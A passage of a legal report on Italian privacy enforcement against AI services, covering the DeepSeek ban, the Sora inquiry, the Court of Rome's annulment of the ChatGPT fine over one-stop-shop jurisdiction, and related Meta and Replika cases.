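Some months later, Longo found that the app was still missing from the stores, but people who had already installed it could use it, and the website still worked in Italy. The Garante had written to Aiip, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest ones, such as Tim, WindTre and Fastweb. It informed Aiip of the breaches but did not ask it to block DeepSeek, because no Italian law allowed it to demand this. Aiip said it was open to dialogue but did not block the service.

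Italian law requires providers to block sites for illegal betting and copyright infringement. The Garante told Longo that without a similar power over unlawful services it could not enforce its decisions. It was considering working with Agcom, the communications authority, or asking Parliament for a new law. Even a blocking law would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

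Ignoring the order can lead to a fine and to criminal liability under Article 170 of the Privacy Code. These penalties matter less to a company with no office or assets in Italy. The Garante has more leverage over a company like Amazon Italia Logistica, which it banned in 2025 from using data about the health, union activity and private lives of more than 1,800 workers at a warehouse north of Rome.

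Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also investigated the two companies behind DeepSeek. It closed the case on 16 December 2025 after accepting their commitments to be more open about the chatbot's false answers, as Cordone reports in *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The commitments would have little point if DeepSeek had no users in Italy, and they fit poorly with the companies' statement that they had no plans to enter the Italian market. However, making them does not amount to accepting that the GDPR applies.

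As of early December 2026, the Garante has not announced an end to its own inquiry or a withdrawal of the order. Its summary of its work in 2025, published in July 2026, mentions the limitation but no outcome. The ban therefore appears to remain in force, almost two years after the Garante imposed it on grounds of urgency.

### Sora

The Garante announced its Sora inquiry on 8 March 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI presented the video generator and before the public could use it. It gave OpenAI 20 days to reply. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Video-Making Service Faces EU Data Privacy Scrutiny* (2024) reported that the Garante was concerned about the processing of personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI's AI model Sora*, the Garante asked how OpenAI trained the algorithm, what kinds of data it collected for training, and whether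 these included personal data, particularly sensitive data. It also asked how releasing Sora in Italy and the rest of the EU would affect data protection.

The request concerned a planned service. The Garante did not accuse OpenAI of a breach, issue a warning or limit any use of data. It has published neither OpenAI's answers nor a decision, possibly because the Irish authority had become the lead authority for OpenAI three weeks before the request and would probably have been responsible for any decision on Sora.

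OpenAI released Sora in December 2024 without offering it in the EU, then opened it to subscribers there at the end of February 2025. In March 2026 it reportedly decided to close the service.

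## Which country's regulator may decide: the annulment of the OpenAI fine

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the ChatGPT fine because the Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead authority more than eight months before the Garante imposed it. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

### How the one-stop shop works

Article 55 GDPR gives each national authority power on its own territory. For cross-border uses of data, Article 56(1), the basis of the one-stop shop, takes priority and puts the lead authority in charge, as the EDPB explained in *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019).

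A company's use of data is cross-border in two cases. In the first, the company uses the data in the context of the activities of establishments in several EU member states. In the second, it has a single establishment in the EU, whose activities involve a use of data that substantially affects people in more than one member state. OpenAI, whose only EU establishment is in Ireland, falls under the second case.

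Under Article 60, the lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and any of them can raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority rejects the objection, the EDPB settles the dispute. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) gives the example of WhatsApp, where other authorities objected to Ireland's draft and the EDPB required a substantially higher fine. But the other authorities cannot object until there is a draft, so a slow lead authority can delay a case for everyone.

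Registering a company is not enough to obtain a lead authority. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, the EDPB said on 13 February 2024 that a company's central administration in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it takes the decisions on data use and has the power to have them implemented. Two days later, Ireland recognised OpenAI's subsidiary. The Garante did not dispute that recognition in court, and the judge did not examine it.

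### From the launch to the annulment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, with no establishment in the EU |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante charges OpenAI |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority formally recognises OpenAI Ireland as an EU establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante imposes the fine |
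| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the fine against a guarantee |
| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the decision |

OpenAI Ireland had existed for almost eleven months when the Irish authority recognised it. The court used the date of recognition to determine which regulator had jurisdiction. It therefore accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but held that the Garante lost the power to decide it twenty days later.

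OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the order to run an information campaign. The court suspended the fine on the condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million from a leading bank or insurer, payable on first demand. OpenAI provided the guarantee in May 2025, and the court cancelled it when annulling the decision.

### Completed and continuing infringements

The Garante accepted that Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority on 15 February 2024, but argued that it could still decide on infringements that had ended before that date. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment when it committed them, so every national authority was competent at the time. The Garante had sent Ireland only the files on continuing infringements, which can be either a single lasting breach or a series of similar ones.

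Both sides relied on the maxim *tempus regit actum*, which means that the law in force at the time governs an act. The Garante argued that the relevant time was when OpenAI committed the infringements, while OpenAI argued that it was when the Garante took its decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) considered the maxim irrelevant because the law had not changed. The GDPR had applied throughout, and the change was a factual one, in that OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

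The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB about this in 2019, and it answered in Opinion 8/2019 that the lead role can pass to another authority until the first one reaches a final decision. If a company creates its first EU establishment before then, "every pending proceeding" moves to the authority of that country. The opinion is not binding law, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide and concluded that the Garante should have transferred the whole case in February 2024.

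The Garante replied that the opinion covers only continuing infringements. It cited paragraph 16, where the EDPB says the questions "mainly relate" to these. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was just noting that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a case about a long infringement.

The court is right about the word, but the rest of the sentence supports the Garante. The EDPB explains that a change of establishment can only matter if the infringements went on for some time, which sounds more like a condition than a remark about frequency. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT also referred specifically to continuing infringements when it wrote in May 2024 that pending cases should go to the new lead authority, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). But the opinion's section on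 new establishments makes no exception for completed infringements, and the EDPB's conclusion depends only on whether the first authority has reached a final decision. On balance the opinion supports the court, though less clearly than the judge suggested.

The court also objected on practical grounds that, if competence depended on the type of infringement, an authority would have to examine the merits of a case to find out whether it could hear it. Any court reviewing the decision would have to do the same. The type is often debatable, and a case about several infringements could be divided between countries. This had happened with OpenAI's training of its models, where the Garante ruled on the company's late choice of a legal basis and left the validity of that basis to Ireland.

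Two legal scholars, Christakis and Monga (2026), answer in *Establish, Then Escape?* that who can act should depend on whether the infringement is over. Some infringements are easy to date. OpenAI had 72 hours to report the data breach of 20 March 2023, and this period ended before it formed its Irish company. An authority can see from the charge alone that such an infringement is over, without first deciding whether it happened. This is much harder to tell for training, which continued after OpenAI had changed its privacy notice.

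The judge also relied on the actions of other authorities, several of which had opened cases about the same conduct and sent their files to Ireland once its regulator took the lead.

### The exceptions and the other nine grounds

An authority that is not in the lead can still act in some cases. The court considered three exceptions and found that none applied:

- Under Article 56(2), an authority can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there. ChatGPT had users across the EU.
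- Under Article 66, it can take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. The fine was a final measure.
- It can act if the lead authority decides not to handle the case, as the EU Court of Justice accepted in a case about Facebook Ireland. Ireland had not declined the OpenAI case.

The court then cited two rulings by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, in which the Garante's power depended on a company or a permanent organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) concludes that the judgment follows a consistent line of case law. But the court also held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI in January 2024, which it could not have done if it always needed such a presence.

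The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not rule on the other nine, which included challenges to each infringement, the amount of the fine and the information campaign. The second ground also concerned competence. OpenAI argued that the infringements were continuing even by the Garante's account, and so fell to Ireland's regulator under the Garante's own distinction. If a higher court restored that distinction, OpenAI could still win on the second ground. The court left each side to pay its own costs because the questions were new.

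### The Meta election feature

The 2024 report describes a case in which the Garante fined Meta, whose lead authority was in another country. Before Italy's general election of 25 September 2022, Meta launched a feature on Facebook and Instagram called Election Day Information. Users who clicked on a reminder to vote went to the Interior Ministry's website. Meta also collected and stored data about how users interacted with the feature.

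Ireland's regulator is Meta's lead authority, so the Garante began with an urgent measure, a warning to Meta in December 2022 not to collect and combine the data or pass it to third parties. The warning was valid for only three months. The Irish regulator then recognised that the Garante was competent under Article 56(2), because the feature substantially affected only people in Italy. Italy's constitutional rules on voting and its election law gave the case a local character. On 22 March 2023 the Garante provisionally limited the processing while it finished its investigation.

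In its final decision of 20 June 2024, the Garante fined Meta €25 million and banned the use of data collected from Italian users through the feature. It warned Meta not to use the feature in other Italian elections without a legal basis, and reprimanded it for poor cooperation. Meta had argued that it was providing a civic service. The Garante answered that a public-interest task needs a basis in law, and that no Italian law had given Meta such a task.

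This case was also divided between two countries. The Garante left transparency and the design of the feature to Ireland, because these concerned the feature as a whole and not just its use in Italy. Divided competence is therefore less of a problem than the court suggested in the OpenAI case, provided the authorities agree on the division first.

The Garante later imposed a much larger fine on Meta, €805 million in November 2026, over a Facebook feature that suggests photos and videos from the user's phone as posts, as Sky TG24 reported in *Garante* (2026). Facebook has offered the feature since 2023, when Meta already had a lead authority in Ireland, so competence could also matter if Meta appeals.

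### Luka and DeepSeek

The ruling does not protect a company that has no EU establishment. But if the company later creates one in a member state, its undecided cases move to that state's authority.

Luka never proved its claim to a Dutch establishment, and the Garante fined it on 10 April 2025. Under the EDPB's rule, competence becomes fixed when the authority reaches its final decision, so Luka cannot undo the fine by opening an EU office now. It could rely on the OpenAI ruling in its appeal only if it proved that it had a genuine establishment before 10 April 2025. The Garante's separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model could still pass to another country's regulator if Luka set up an establishment there.

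According to Christakis and Monga, DeepSeek still has no EU establishment, and a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a genuine office in another EU country, the Garante would have to transfer its unfinished inquiry there. The order of January 2025 would probably survive, because the Garante called it definitive and based it on breaches it had already declared, and the EDPB says a change of lead authority does not retroactively invalidate earlier measures. DeepSeek could argue that an order adopted pending an investigation is not a final decision, but even then the order would have been valid when the Garante issued it.

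### Changing regulator in mid-case

Critics fear that a company can now launch across the EU without an establishment, see which authorities open cases, and then set up in the country whose authority it prefers. ADVANT Nctm, looking at the same possibility from the company's side, calls the choice of country and the speed of recognition there "a strategic lever for risk management".

OpenAI formed its Irish company six days before the Garante blocked ChatGPT and ten months before the charges, so it is not a very good example of such a plan. The EDPB also tried to prevent abuse by requiring companies to prove that their establishment is real and lasting. This should stop sham offices, but a company could still open a genuine one at a convenient time.

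One advantage of the rule is that the date of a final decision is easy to establish. Another is that a single lead authority reduces the risk of conflicting decisions about the same conduct. Without the rule, each authority that had opened a case about ChatGPT could have reached its own conclusion about the launch. The lead authority can also enforce its decision more easily because the company has an establishment in its country.

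The French and Swedish authorities had asked the EDPB whether competence might become fixed earlier, for example when an authority opens its investigation or its formal decision-making procedure. Such a rule could have been just as clear. If the date of the charges had decided the matter, the Garante would have kept the OpenAI case by twenty days, and no company could change its regulator after being charged. But several authorities might have charged OpenAI before February 2024, and each would then have kept its own case. The EDPB's rule prevents such conflicts better, but it lets companies move their cases.

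It is less clear whether Ireland can punish what OpenAI did before it had an establishment there. Christakis and Monga doubt it, because a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment. The GDPR's definition of cross-border use supports them, since it covers only data used in the context of an EU establishment's activities, and OpenAI had no EU establishment in November 2022. The court quoted the definition but did not apply it to that period. If Christakis and Monga are right, the Garante lost its power to punish OpenAI for the launch, and no other authority gained that power.

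The EDPB evidently assumed otherwise. It wrote that a transferred case "will continue" under the new lead authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not rule on earlier conduct. The EDPB's position is reasonable for training or transparency, but it works less well for the failed information campaign, because the Irish regulator would have to punish OpenAI for disobeying an order that the Garante had issued in April 2023, when it was still competent. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

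### The possible appeal and the Irish files

The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 without the court's reasons and said it could not yet decide whether to appeal. The reasons became public on 28 May. Italian law allows an appeal in these cases only to the Court of Cassation. In June, PPC Land still described such an appeal as possible, and none appears to have been reported since. The normal deadline is six months from the judgment's publication, not counting August, so it may already have passed.

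The Irish regulator holds the files the Garante sent it on continuing infringements, including those on training and on false statements about people. It also holds files from other authorities. The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision but did not itself order the transfer of the remaining files.

By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, although one authority's representative had said shortly after the Italian fine that its decision was ready. In June, ADVANT Nctm wrote that Ireland would "presumably" take up the infringements in the annulled decision.

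The privacy campaign group noyb says that only 0.6% of the fines the Irish authority has announced against large companies have been collected, though companies are still contesting many of them in court. The authority has had more success with AI companies, without fining them. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and easier ways to object. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.
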